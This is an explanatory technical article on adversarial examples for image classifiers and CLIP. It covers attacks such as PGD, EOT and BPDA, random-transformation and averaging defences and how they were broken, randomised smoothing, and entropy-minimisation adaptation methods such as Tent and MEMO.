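# Test-time defences against adversarial examples: augmented views, entropy-based prompt tuning and their limits

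## Adversarial images, CLIP and how a defence is tested

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "lorry". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, and they share a weakness that researchers have studied since 2013. Small, deliberate changes to the pixels, which a person doesn't notice, can make the network return a wrong label. A picture changed in this way is called an adversarial example. A test-time defence does not change the trained network. It tries to undo the attack when each picture arrives, typically by making many altered copies of the picture and combining the network's predictions on them.

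Most recent defences of this kind protect CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021 that classifies a picture by comparing it with short texts. Whether such a defence works depends a good deal on what the attacker knows.

### The attacker's problem

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an altered image that is close to the original under some measure of distance but that the classifier labels incorrectly. The usual measure is the largest change to any single pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm), and the perturbation budget, ε, is the limit on that change. Digital images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers rescale these values to between 0 and 1, so they write budgets as fractions of 255. A budget of ε = 1/255 lets the attacker move every value up or down by one level, while 8/255 allows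 changes of up to eight levels, which are still hard to see.

Within the budget the attacker wants to do as much damage as possible, and a loss function puts a number on the damage. The common choice is the cross-entropy loss, L = −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the classifier gives to the true label y. The loss is close to zero when the classifier is confidently right and grows as p_y falls. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat an attack as a maximisation:

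$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

Here f is the classifier, x the original image and δ the perturbation, with one entry for each pixel value.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, ask every defence paper to state a threat model, meaning the attacker's goal, the changes they can make and their knowledge of the system. In the usual setting, the attacker succeeds by causing any wrong label, can change every pixel by up to ε, and has a full copy of the network, including its weights ("white-box" access). Carlini and colleagues concede that this pixel budget matches real threats poorly, but they still think testing against it is useful because a model that fails within the budget will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too.

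Test results consist of clean accuracy, the percentage of unaltered test images that the classifier labels correctly, and robust accuracy, the percentage that it still labels correctly under attack.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to attack the maximisation is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It works like this:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
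2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives for every pixel value the rate at which the loss would rise if that value rose.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move every pixel value by a small fixed step α in the direction of its sign.
4. Project the result back into the permitted set: wherever a value has strayed further than ε from the original, return it to the limit, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
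5. Go back to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds (ten in "PGD-10").

In symbols, with Π for the projection, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(f(x^t), y)\big).$$

A single round with α = ε is an older and weaker attack, the fast gradient sign method.

The loss surface has many separate peaks, so PGD could in principle get stuck on a poor one. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. This was too optimistic about PGD as people actually run it. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traced failures to the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. When p_y is so close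 to 1 that the computer rounds it to 1, the gradient becomes exactly zero and PGD cannot improve its attack from that point. On one published model, this happened to almost every gradient entry. Dividing the model's raw outputs by a constant, which changes none of its decisions, made the attack far more effective.

Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, combines two versions of PGD that set their own step size with two other attacks, one of which uses no gradients. It needs no manual tuning. They ran it on more than 50 published models. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10%.

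### How CLIP classifies

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP's two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, each turn their input into a feature vector, which is a list of numbers. Training raises the cosine similarity between the vectors of an image and its own text, and lowers it for mismatched pairs. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

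To classify an image among K classes, the user writes a sentence for each class, by default "A photo of a {label}." with the class name filled in. The text encoder turns these sentences into vectors t_1, …, t_K, the image encoder turns the image into a vector z, and a softmax converts the similarities into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(\cos(z,t_k)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(\cos(z,t_j)/\tau)}$$

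Radford and colleagues call this zero-shot classification because CLIP needs no labelled examples from the target dataset. The temperature τ sets how sharply the probabilities respond to differences in similarity. CLIP learns τ during training, with a cap that prevents the similarities from being multiplied by more than 100. This cap corresponds to τ = 0.01, the value people usually use when running CLIP.

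Dividing by 0.01 has a large effect. Suppose there are only two classes, cat and dog, and a photograph of a cat has similarity 0.26 to the cat sentence and 0.22 to the dog sentence. The lead of 0.04 becomes a difference of 4 in the exponent, and the probability of "cat" is 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 98.2%. Now let an attacker shift both similarities by a few hundredths:

| | Similarity to "cat" | Similarity to "dog" | Probability of "cat" |
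|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.26 | 0.22 | 98.2% |
| Each shifted by 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 50% |
| Each shifted by 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 1.8% |

The low temperature turns a narrow lead in similarity into near certainty, both before and after the attack. It is not itself the weakness, because the label depends only on which similarity is higher. With τ = 1 the label would flip at the same point, but the probabilities would be 51% and 49%. A confident CLIP prediction is therefore weak evidence that an attacker would need a large perturbation to change it.

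A very small perturbation is enough to fool CLIP. Fu and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, report PGD-10 results for a mid-sized CLIP model on nine datasets at ε = 1/255, which lets the attack change each colour value by at most one level. Accuracy falls from 87.4% to 1.0% on pet breeds and from 83.9% to 0.7% on food dishes. Averaged over the nine datasets, clean accuracy is 59.6% and robust accuracy is 2.4%.

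The main alternative to a test-time defence is adversarial fine-tuning, in which the defender attacks labelled training images and trains CLIP further until it resists those attacks. This takes a lot of computation and usually lowers the model's clean accuracy somewhat.

### Natural shift and attack

The collapse is surprising because CLIP is known for its robustness. Radford and colleagues tested it on seven collections of images that differ from ImageNet, the standard set of labelled photographs. These collections include sketches, artistic renderings and video frames. A conventional network trained on ImageNet makes five times as many mistakes on them as on ImageNet's own test images. CLIP reduced this gap in accuracy by up to 75%.

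Sketches and video frames are cases of natural distribution shift, a difference between training and test images that nobody designed to cause errors. The test set is a fixed sample. Somebody collected it without consulting the model, and accuracy on it is an ordinary average. Under attack each image x_i is replaced by the worst version of itself that the budget allows:

$$\text{shift: } \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbf 1[f(x_i)=y_i] \qquad\quad \text{attack: } \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\mathbf 1[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i]$$

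The symbol **1** equals 1 when the label is right and 0 when it is wrong. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) makes a similar contrast for artificial damage to images, between average performance over a set of corruptions and the lowest performance over small perturbations tailored to the classifier. Artificial blur belongs with sketches here, because whoever blurs the picture does not choose the blur for its effect on this particular network.

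By a rough calculation, a tailored perturbation can change the loss hundreds of times more than random noise of the same size. For tiny perturbations, the loss changes by approximately the sum of gradient times change over all pixel values. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values. If the attacker moves each value by ε in the direction of its gradient, all the contributions add up. If random noise moves each value up or down by ε, most contributions cancel, and the typical total is smaller by a factor of about √150,528, or 388, when the gradient entries are of similar size. A classifier can therefore label an image correctly under hundreds of samples of random noise and still misclassify it under an adversarial perturbation of the same size per pixel.

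For the same reason, random sampling is a poor way to find the worst case. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who runs a million trials has less than a 0.1% chance of seeing it fail. An attacker instead uses optimisation to search for an input that makes the system fail.

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that robustness to artificial changes is at most a weak predictor of robustness to natural shifts. This matters because several defences for CLIP grew out of prompt tuning, which adjusts the input vectors of the text prompt. Researchers first applied prompt tuning image by image to cope with natural shift.

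### Why robust accuracy is only an upper bound

The minimum in the attack formula ranges over more perturbations than anyone can check. PGD searches for a bad one, and when it comes back empty-handed there are two explanations: no harmful perturbation exists within the budget, or one exists and PGD missed it. The measured figure counts the image as robust either way. A success, by contrast, is conclusive, because the attacker can show the image. It follows that

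$$\text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{measured robust accuracy},$$

and Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, warn that such upper bounds may give a false sense of security. A better attack can only bring the bound down. Suppose two attacks each fool 40 of 100 images, with 20 images in common. Each alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%, but together they fool 60 images, and the bound is 40%. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner therefore recommend taking the most successful attack separately for each image, instead of reporting the single attack with the best average.

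Lower bounds on robustness come from mathematical proofs that no perturbation within ε changes the label. These proofs mostly require networks built for the purpose, and Carlini and colleagues note that provable robustness tends to be far smaller than estimated robustness.

A few checks help show whether a defence is strong or was only tested against a weak attack. A larger perturbation budget should always make the attacker more successful, and an unlimited budget should reduce accuracy to zero, since the attacker could replace the whole image. Attacks with access to gradients should do better than attacks without it. If a paper on a defence reports otherwise, the gradients used in the attack are probably unreliable.

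### Defence-unaware and adaptive attacks

Let f be the static model, the network without its defence, and F the whole defended system. A defence-unaware attacker maximises the loss L(f(x+δ), y) and then submits the resulting image to F. An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and maximises L(F(x+δ), y) or a substitute for it.

Whether the attacker expects the defence matters because ordinary adversarial examples are fragile. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier findings that they often stop working after minor transformations of the image. A defence that only crops or shifts the image may therefore score well against an attacker who did not expect it, but that score is little evidence of how well it would work against one who did.

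Kerckhoffs' principle, long established in security engineering, is to assume that the enemy knows the system and to keep secret only something small and easily replaced, like a key. Carlini and colleagues apply it to classifiers. They see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence, and call resistance to such an attacker "an absolute bare-minimum". A defence may still use secret random numbers, drawn afresh for every image, as long as the attacker knows their distribution.

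Randomness and steps through which no useful gradient flows both hinder adaptive attacks on test-time defences, but there is a standard tool for dealing with each.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with randomness. If the defence transforms the image at random before classifying it, the gradient for one draw may point in a direction that is useless for the next. The attacker instead raises the average over the distribution T of transformations t, using the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

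$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb E_{t\sim T}\, f(t(x)) \;=\; \mathbb E_{t\sim T}\,\nabla_x f(t(x)) \;\approx\; \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

At each step, the attacker draws m new transformations, computes a gradient for each and moves along their mean. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues invented the method to make physical objects that fool a classifier from many viewpoints, and their 3D-printed turtle was classified as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used it against a defence that switches off parts of the network at random, and ten draws per step were enough to reduce accuracy to 0% at ε = 0.031, or about 8/255. The attack needs m times as much computation, but they argue that a model is no more robust because fooling it takes ten seconds instead of one.

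Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) deals with steps that have no usable gradient. Rounding is the simplest case. A rounded value stays constant and then jumps, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere, and PGD stalls. With BPDA the attacker runs the image through the real defence on the way forward, and on the way back, when computing the gradient, substitutes a smooth function that behaves similarly. If the defence is a preprocessing step g that returns nearly the same image, the substitute can be the identity function, which amounts to

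$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u=g(x)}.$$

BPDA's gradient is slightly wrong, but it is accurate enough for an attack to succeed over many steps. One defence from 2018 converted each colour value into a row of zeros and ones, using a rule similar to rounding. At ε = 0.031, the attack published with this defence reduced the model's accuracy to 50%, and BPDA reduced it to 0%.

Using BPDA or AutoAttack does not by itself make a test adaptive. Croce and colleagues caution that BPDA with the identity function can be weak when the defence runs many rounds of optimisation, and that AutoAttack was not designed for defences that optimise at test time. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defences from leading conferences, all of which had been published with an attempt at an adaptive evaluation. No single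 strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and they concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

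## Random transformations and averaged views, 2017 to 2022

An attack like PGD fits its perturbation to one exact grid of pixels, where the effects of all its small changes add up. If the defender shifts the attacked image by a few pixels before the network receives it, each change lands on a different position, where the gradient may have the opposite sign. Many of the effects then cancel, and the perturbation behaves more like random noise. The network still recognises the object because it learned in training to recognise objects anywhere in the frame.

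Test-time defences that exploit this difference appeared at the end of 2017. In their general form they draw n random transformations t_1, …, t_n, run the network f on each altered copy of the image (an augmented view) and average the predicted probabilities:

$$g_n(x) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{softmax}\big(f(t_i(x))\big)$$

The defended system returns the class with the highest average, a step researchers call ensembling. Some defences instead use a single view and rely on the transformation alone.

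### Crops, quilts and random padding

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tried five transformations on ImageNet photographs:

- **Cropping and rescaling.** Take 30 random crops of 90 by 90 pixels from the 224 by 224 image, enlarge each to full size and average the predictions.
- **Bit-depth reduction.** Round the colour values to 3 bits.
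- **JPEG compression**, at quality 75 out of 100.
- **Total variation minimisation.** Discard a random half of the pixel values and reconstruct the smoothest image that fits the rest.
- **Image quilting.** Rebuild the picture from patches of 5 by 5 pixels, taken from a store of one million patches of clean photographs, so that no pixel the attacker touched remains.

Their attackers had the network and its weights but did not know about the transformation. Without a defence, the attacks fooled the network on nearly every image. With the average over 30 crops, it labelled 40 to 60% of the attacked images correctly, against a ceiling of 76% on clean images. Total variation minimisation and quilting reached 30 to 40%. Cropping may have done better partly because the network had been trained on random crops but not on quilted images. Guo and colleagues therefore retrained networks on transformed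 images. When they attacked these networks directly, still without accounting for the transformation, the better defences labelled up to about half of the images correctly.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, proposed something simpler. Their defence resizes a 299 by 299 image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels and pads it with zeros to 331 by 331, at a random position. There are 12,528 possible outcomes. They tested on images that all their undefended networks classified correctly, so accuracy before any attack was 100% by construction, and the defence lowered it to 97.3% for Inception-v3, a standard ImageNet network. For the same network, accuracy under attack was as follows:

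| Attacker | Fast gradient sign, ε = 10/255 | DeepFool | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence in place | 33.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Unaware of the defence | 52.4% | 98.3% | 96.9% |
| Attacks one fixed padding pattern | 51.8% | 98.2% | 97.4% |
| Attacks 21 fixed patterns together | 32.8% | 81.3% | 62.9% |

DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack run for many rounds and fool the static model every time, but the defence reverses nearly all of their effect. The one-step fast gradient sign method does more damage to the defended model, although it is weaker against the static one. Xie and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because many rounds of optimisation fit the perturbation closely to one network and input layout. A second reason is probably that DeepFool looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, so its images end up barely on the wrong side and almost any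 disturbance can push them back.

Moving the pixels of an attacked image restores more accuracy than changing their colour. When Xie and colleagues resized the image by a single pixel, from 330 to 331, accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack rose from 2.6% to 97.8%. Random changes of brightness, which leave every pixel in place, raised it only to 34.5%.

The defence also came second of 107 in a competition at the NIPS 2017 conference. Xie and colleagues added it to an adversarially trained network, flipped the image half of the time and averaged the predictions over 30 random patterns. Their entry scored 0.924 against 156 attacks. The adversarially trained network alone scored 0.773 and came 56th.

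In the bottom row of the table, an attacker who considered just 21 of the 12,528 patterns reduced accuracy by 34 percentage points using the Carlini–Wagner attack. This should have been a warning, but Xie and colleagues argued that nobody could go much further, since attacking all the patterns at once would be "computationally impossible".

### Attacks on the whole distribution

The attacker does not need all the patterns. Expectation over transformation (EOT) draws a few new ones at each step, so the perturbation can't become tied to a fixed set. Athalye and colleagues used it on the padding defence at ε = 0.031 and reduced accuracy to 0.0%, from the 32.8% that Xie and colleagues had reported under their strongest attack. They made the network return a class they had picked at random beforehand, and counted an attack as successful only if the defended network was wrong on all ten tries.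 They concluded that the 21-pattern attack had overfitted to its patterns. The original figures are consistent with this, since the Carlini–Wagner images fooled the network almost every time under the chosen patterns (0.6% accuracy) but failed under most new ones.

Athalye and colleagues broke the defences of Guo and colleagues in the same way. EOT alone was enough against cropping. They used BPDA, with the identity function as the substitute gradient, against bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression, and combined both methods against total variation minimisation and quilting. The strongest defence had kept over 60% accuracy at the smallest perturbation budget Guo and colleagues considered, 1% of the image's Euclidean norm. The new attacks reduced its accuracy to 0% at the same budget.

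Both papers appeared at the ICLR 2018 conference, and Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from it in all. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, which deny the attacker a usable gradient but leave the adversarial examples in place. They broke six of these completely and one partly. Two of the seven cleaned the image with a generative model, a network that has learned what typical pictures look like. The reported accuracy of one, PixelDefend, fell from 46% to 9% at ε = 0.031 on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. The other, Defense-GAN, was the one they broke only partly, and it kept 55% accuracy on handwritten digits. The two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients were forms of adversarial training, and the one by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

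These attacks did not need EOT. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), repeated them with one random draw per step instead of 30. Against the defence of Guo and colleagues, the attack succeeded on 99.0% of images with 1,000 steps and a smaller step size. Against random padding, it succeeded on 100% with 200 steps, whereas the earlier attack had computed 30,000 gradients. The 2017 defences were not very random, and PGD already averages over the randomness because each of its many small steps uses a different draw.

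### Twenty-five transformations at once

One response was to add more randomness. Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019), in *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, combined many individually weak defences into one, known as BaRT. For each image, BaRT randomly chooses several transformations, their order and the strength of each. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) lists JPEG compression, swirling, added noise, zooming, colour changes and denoising among BaRT's groups of transformations.

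*Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, from NVIDIA, combines transformations from a set of 25. The team could always defeat each one on its own, but hoped that no single perturbation would survive all the combinations. With up to ten transformations per image, ImageNet accuracy was 65% on clean images, down from 76%, and 36% under attack. With five, it was 16% under attack. An adversarially trained network had an accuracy of 1.5% in the same comparison, hence the paper's claim of a 24-fold improvement. The attacks took the whole range of random transformations into account, whereas the strongest attack in the 2017 tests had considered only 21 fixed patterns. They used EOT with 40 draws, together with BPDA, and all the attacks together took almost a year of computing time on an NVIDIA DGX machine.

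The weak point was the BPDA part. Several of the transformations have no usable gradient, so Raff and colleagues trained small neural networks to imitate the transformations and sent the gradient through the imitations. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, rebuilt BaRT, whose code and weights were not public, and tried other gradients at ε = 16/255. They used Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet:

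| Gradient the attacker uses | Full BaRT | Differentiable transformations only |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.1% | 87.4% |
| Trained imitations | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Identity function | 36.5% | 41.3% |
| Exact gradient wherever one exists | 25.2% | 26.1% |

The trained imitations worked worse than pretending that the transformations did nothing. Sitawarin and colleagues give several reasons, the clearest of which concerns cropping. Each output pixel of the imitation network depends only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, but cropping and then enlarging a 224-pixel image can move a pixel much further, so no amount of training would let the network imitate a crop. Errors also accumulate when the attacker chains several poor imitations, and a single bad one can ruin the whole gradient. The original evaluation was adaptive in design, but it still left accuracy about twice as high as a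 better gradient did.

Sitawarin and colleagues then asked whether BaRT's weakness was only a poor choice of transformations. They assembled 33 transformations, replaced the non-differentiable ones with smooth alternatives and used an automated search to tune the probability and strength of each one for maximum robustness. On Imagenette, the resulting defence had 89.0% clean accuracy, 70.8% under standard PGD with EOT, 85.5% under AutoAttack and 6.3% under an attack they designed themselves.

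All three attacks had full access to the same defended network. The difference lies in how noisy their gradients are. Standard EOT computes a loss for each view and averages the losses. The new attack averages the network's raw outputs F over the views first, and then raises the lead of the best wrong class over the right one:

$$\max_{j\ne y} F_j - F_y, \qquad F = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f(t_i(x))$$

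This gradient varies less from draw to draw. The attack also gives more weight to the gradient that flows through the network's shortcut connections, which is more consistent between views. It uses momentum, so each step continues partly in the direction of earlier ones. No single change was enough. Accuracy fell to 23% with the new optimiser alone and to 51% with everything except momentum. It took more than a thousand steps to level off.

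AutoAttack did badly because its component attacks usually stop at the network's first mistake. That is sensible for a deterministic model, but a random defence may make the mistake only on that particular draw and classify the same input correctly on the next.

Testing with AutoAttack alone would have put the defence's robust accuracy at 85.5%, when the true figure is at most 6.3%. On CIFAR-10 the gap was narrower, with 33.8% under standard EOT and 29.9% under the new attack, so the defence kept some robustness there. That was still below the 45.3% that Sitawarin and colleagues measured for ordinary adversarial training. On Imagenette, adversarial training kept 37.1%, though with lower clean accuracy (78.3%).

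### When the network learns to ignore the transformation

Gao and colleagues argue that more randomness doesn't solve the problem, because training the network to tolerate the transformations removes the protection they gave. Strong transformations damage clean accuracy, so the defender has to train the network on transformed images until it classifies them accurately. In the ideal case the network becomes invariant, meaning F(t(x)) = F(x) for every image x and every transformation t the defence can draw. The defended system is then the same function as the static model, so every adversarial example for one works on the other.

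They prove a version of this for a toy problem. Each input is a single number x, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and mean +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The best classifier returns the sign of x. The attacker may move x by up to ε towards the wrong side. The defence adds a random number θ to x, with mean 1 and standard deviation σ, as a crude stand-in for a transformation that shifts the data and makes it noisier. The defender can leave the classifier as it is or retrain it, which amounts to subtracting the mean shift of 1. The defender can also take a majority vote over many draws of θ, which in the limit restores the original classifier exactly.

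Putting ε = 0.5 and σ = 1 into their formulas gives these values:

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise added, no retraining | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Noise added, retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Retrained, majority vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues define robust accuracy as in the last column, as a share of the inputs that the classifier gets right before the attack. By that measure, the defence helps most when the classifier is least adapted to it, and the benefit disappears as the defender recovers clean accuracy. Robust accuracy is usually counted over all inputs, and by that measure the defence never helps in this example. It looks more robust under the first definition only because the defended classifier already misclassifies many of the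 inputs that an attacker would have flipped.

The theorem covers this toy setting and may not carry over fully to real networks. Full invariance has to hold for attacked images too, and real networks are far from it. Under random padding, Inception-v3 kept its label on 97.3% of clean images but changed its answer on nearly all the images made by an unaware attacker. This difference leaves room for a defence to work. However, Gao and colleagues found the same pattern in experiments with realistic models, where robustness dropped when they fine-tuned the network on images processed by the defence. The trade-off would also be hard to avoid in practice, since anyone who deploys a defence wants to recover the lost clean accuracy.

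Tramèr and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion from their case studies, where randomness rarely helped when it was added to a defence without a principled reason.

### Averaging without randomness

*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Test-time Transformation Ensembling* (2021) introduced TTE, which averages a network's predictions over a fixed set of flips and crops rather than random ones. TTE is added to networks that already have a defence, and it made several of the leading ones on CIFAR-10 more robust with almost no loss of clean accuracy. It also improved defences with a mathematical guarantee.

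This proposal is more modest than BaRT, since the underlying defence supplies most of the robustness and averaging adds to it. It is also easier to test, because flips and crops are differentiable and the set of views is fixed. An attacker can therefore run ordinary PGD on the whole average and get its exact gradient, without EOT or BPDA. This avoids the main difficulty with BaRT, where noisy gradients could make the defence look more robust than it was.

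Averaging can even help an attacker who accounts for the views. It stabilises the prediction around the class with the highest average score, so if the perturbation has already made that a wrong class, adding more views only makes the wrong answer more certain.

### Randomised smoothing

In one case the average does come with a proof. Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, classifies many noisy copies and returns the most frequent class. Cohen and colleagues used it in 2019 to obtain an ImageNet classifier with certified robustness, as *Random Transformation of Image Brightness for Adversarial Attack* (2021) notes. If the top class has probability p_A under the noise and the runner-up at most p_B, no perturbation with a Euclidean norm below R can change the result:

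$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. When nothing is known about the runner-up class, p_B can be as large as 1 − p_A, and the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

The shorter formula has a geometric explanation. The simplest case is a network that returns the top class on one side of a flat boundary and another class on the other side. If the image lies at distance d from the boundary, a noisy copy stays on the top class's side with probability Φ(d/σ). Setting this equal to p_A gives d = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). An attacker has to move the image by at least d before half of the noisy copies fall in the other class. A real network has a more complicated boundary, but the Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that the flat one is the worst case. For any other region with the same p_A, a shift of the same length reduces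 the top class's probability by no more than it would with the flat boundary.

The guarantee therefore holds for any classifier and against every attack, including ones nobody has invented. The difficulty is its size. With σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.9,

$$R = 0.25 \times 1.2816 \approx 0.32.$$

Compare this with the pixel budgets used elsewhere. If the attacker changes each of the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image by 4/255, the Euclidean norm of the perturbation is

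$$\sqrt{150{,}528}\times\frac{4}{255} \approx 6.1,$$

or 19 times the certified radius. Even at ε = 1/255 the norm can reach 1.5. Conversely, a radius of 0.32 guarantees the label only against pixel budgets up to about 0.2/255, a fifth of one colour level. The proof makes no assumptions about the network, so the same arithmetic applies to CLIP models that take images of this size.

A more confident classifier does not close the gap, because the defender has to estimate p_A from samples. Even if all of 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label, the defender can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p_A is at least 0.99993, which gives a radius of 0.95. The defender could instead add more noise, but certifying a radius of 6.1 at p_A = 0.9 would require a σ of about 4.75. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so no classifier could recognise the object under that much noise.

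## Entropy minimisation on augmented views for natural shift, 2020 to 2024

Between 2020 and 2024, researchers also used altered copies of test images to address natural distribution shift, such as sketches or blur, rather than attacks. They adjusted networks trained on ordinary photographs after the test images had arrived, to make them more accurate on such images. Ordinary training lowers the cross-entropy loss, which requires the true label. That label is unavailable at test time, so these methods lower the entropy of the network's own predictions instead.

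### Why entropy can stand in for labels

The entropy of a prediction p over K classes is

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^K p_k \log p_k.$$

It is zero when one class has all the probability, and reaches its maximum, log K, when all classes are equally likely.

*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) minimises entropy because confident predictions are more often right. On artificially damaged images from CIFAR-100, predictions with lower entropy had lower error rates, and heavier damage raised both the entropy and the loss. Entropy can therefore roughly estimate the loss when there are no labels. *MEMO* (Zhang, Levine and Finn, 2021) adds a geometric argument. The true boundaries between classes probably run through regions that contain few images. An uncertain prediction suggests that the network's boundary is too close to the image, and lowering the entropy moves the boundary away.

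Neither argument shows which class is right. If a network classifies a picture of a cat as 60% "dog" and 40% "cat", the easiest way to lower the entropy is to raise "dog" to 100%. This is always possible for a single prediction, and it never changes the answer. Tent avoids this by optimising parameters shared across a batch of images (64 on ImageNet), so that the clearer images influence the predictions for the doubtful ones.

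Tent changes only the normalisation layers, which rescale each channel of the network's internal signals:

$$x' = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

In each normalisation layer, Tent replaces the mean μ and standard deviation σ from training with those of the current batch. It then takes a gradient step on the layers' scale γ and shift β to lower the entropy of the batch's predictions, and uses the new values from the next batch on. These scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. When Wang and colleagues updated all the parameters, the network never did better than it had without adaptation.

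On ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of artificial damage to images at five strengths, Tent reached 56.0% accuracy. Replacing only μ and σ gave 50.1%, and a network trained on adversarial noise reached 49.8%. Tent failed where the network started out mostly wrong. For a network trained on handwritten digits and tested on photographed house numbers, it lowered accuracy from 28.7% to 20.2%, probably because most of the predictions it reinforced were wrong. It also did not help on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of ordinary photographs.

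Sharing parameters across a batch doesn't fully rule out useless solutions either. *Semantic Anchor Transport* (2024) points out that a batch's entropy is also minimal when every image in it gets the same arbitrary label.

### Marginal entropy and MEMO

Tent needs many images at once. MEMO, short for marginal entropy minimisation with one test point, replaces the batch with n augmented views of a single image. Let p_i be the prediction on view i. MEMO minimises the marginal entropy, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction:

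$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_{k=1}^K \bar p_k \log \bar p_k, \qquad \bar p = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n p_i$$

The pointwise entropy takes the two operations in the opposite order. It computes the entropy of each view's prediction and then averages the results. A case with two views of a cat and two classes, cat and dog, shows the difference:

| Probability of "cat" in the two views | Average | Pointwise entropy | Marginal entropy |
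|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

When the views confidently disagree, the pointwise entropy is as low as when they agree, but the marginal entropy is at its maximum. Marginal entropy is low only if the views are confident and favour the same class. Later defences split it into two terms along these lines. As the bottom row shows, marginal entropy can't distinguish two views that are confidently wrong in the same way from two that are right.

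MEMO makes its views with AugMix, which mixes several simple image distortions. It takes one gradient step on all the network's parameters, then classifies the original image with the adapted network. It restores the pretrained parameters before each new test image. When Zhang and colleagues let the changes accumulate across images in preliminary experiments, the network tended to collapse to predicting the same label for every image with maximal confidence.

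The table compares the accuracy of MEMO with that of averaging the predictions on the augmented views, for a small vision transformer designed for robustness and a larger network pretrained on billions of Instagram images. ImageNet-R consists of artistic renditions, and ImageNet-A consists of unusually hard photographs.

| | Transformer, ImageNet-R | Transformer, ImageNet-A | Instagram network, ImageNet-A |
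|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 47.7% | 26.1% | 45.1% |
| Averaging only | 51.0% | 31.1% | 50.9% |
| MEMO | 56.2% | 30.2% | 56.8% |

Adapting the network was clearly better than averaging in two of the three comparisons and slightly worse in the third. Agreement between views contributed less than the argument for marginal entropy implies. When Zhang and colleagues minimised pointwise entropy for the transformer instead, they got 55.8% on ImageNet-R and 30.3% on ImageNet-A, almost the same as with MEMO. Most of the gain from adaptation seems to have come from making predictions more confident.

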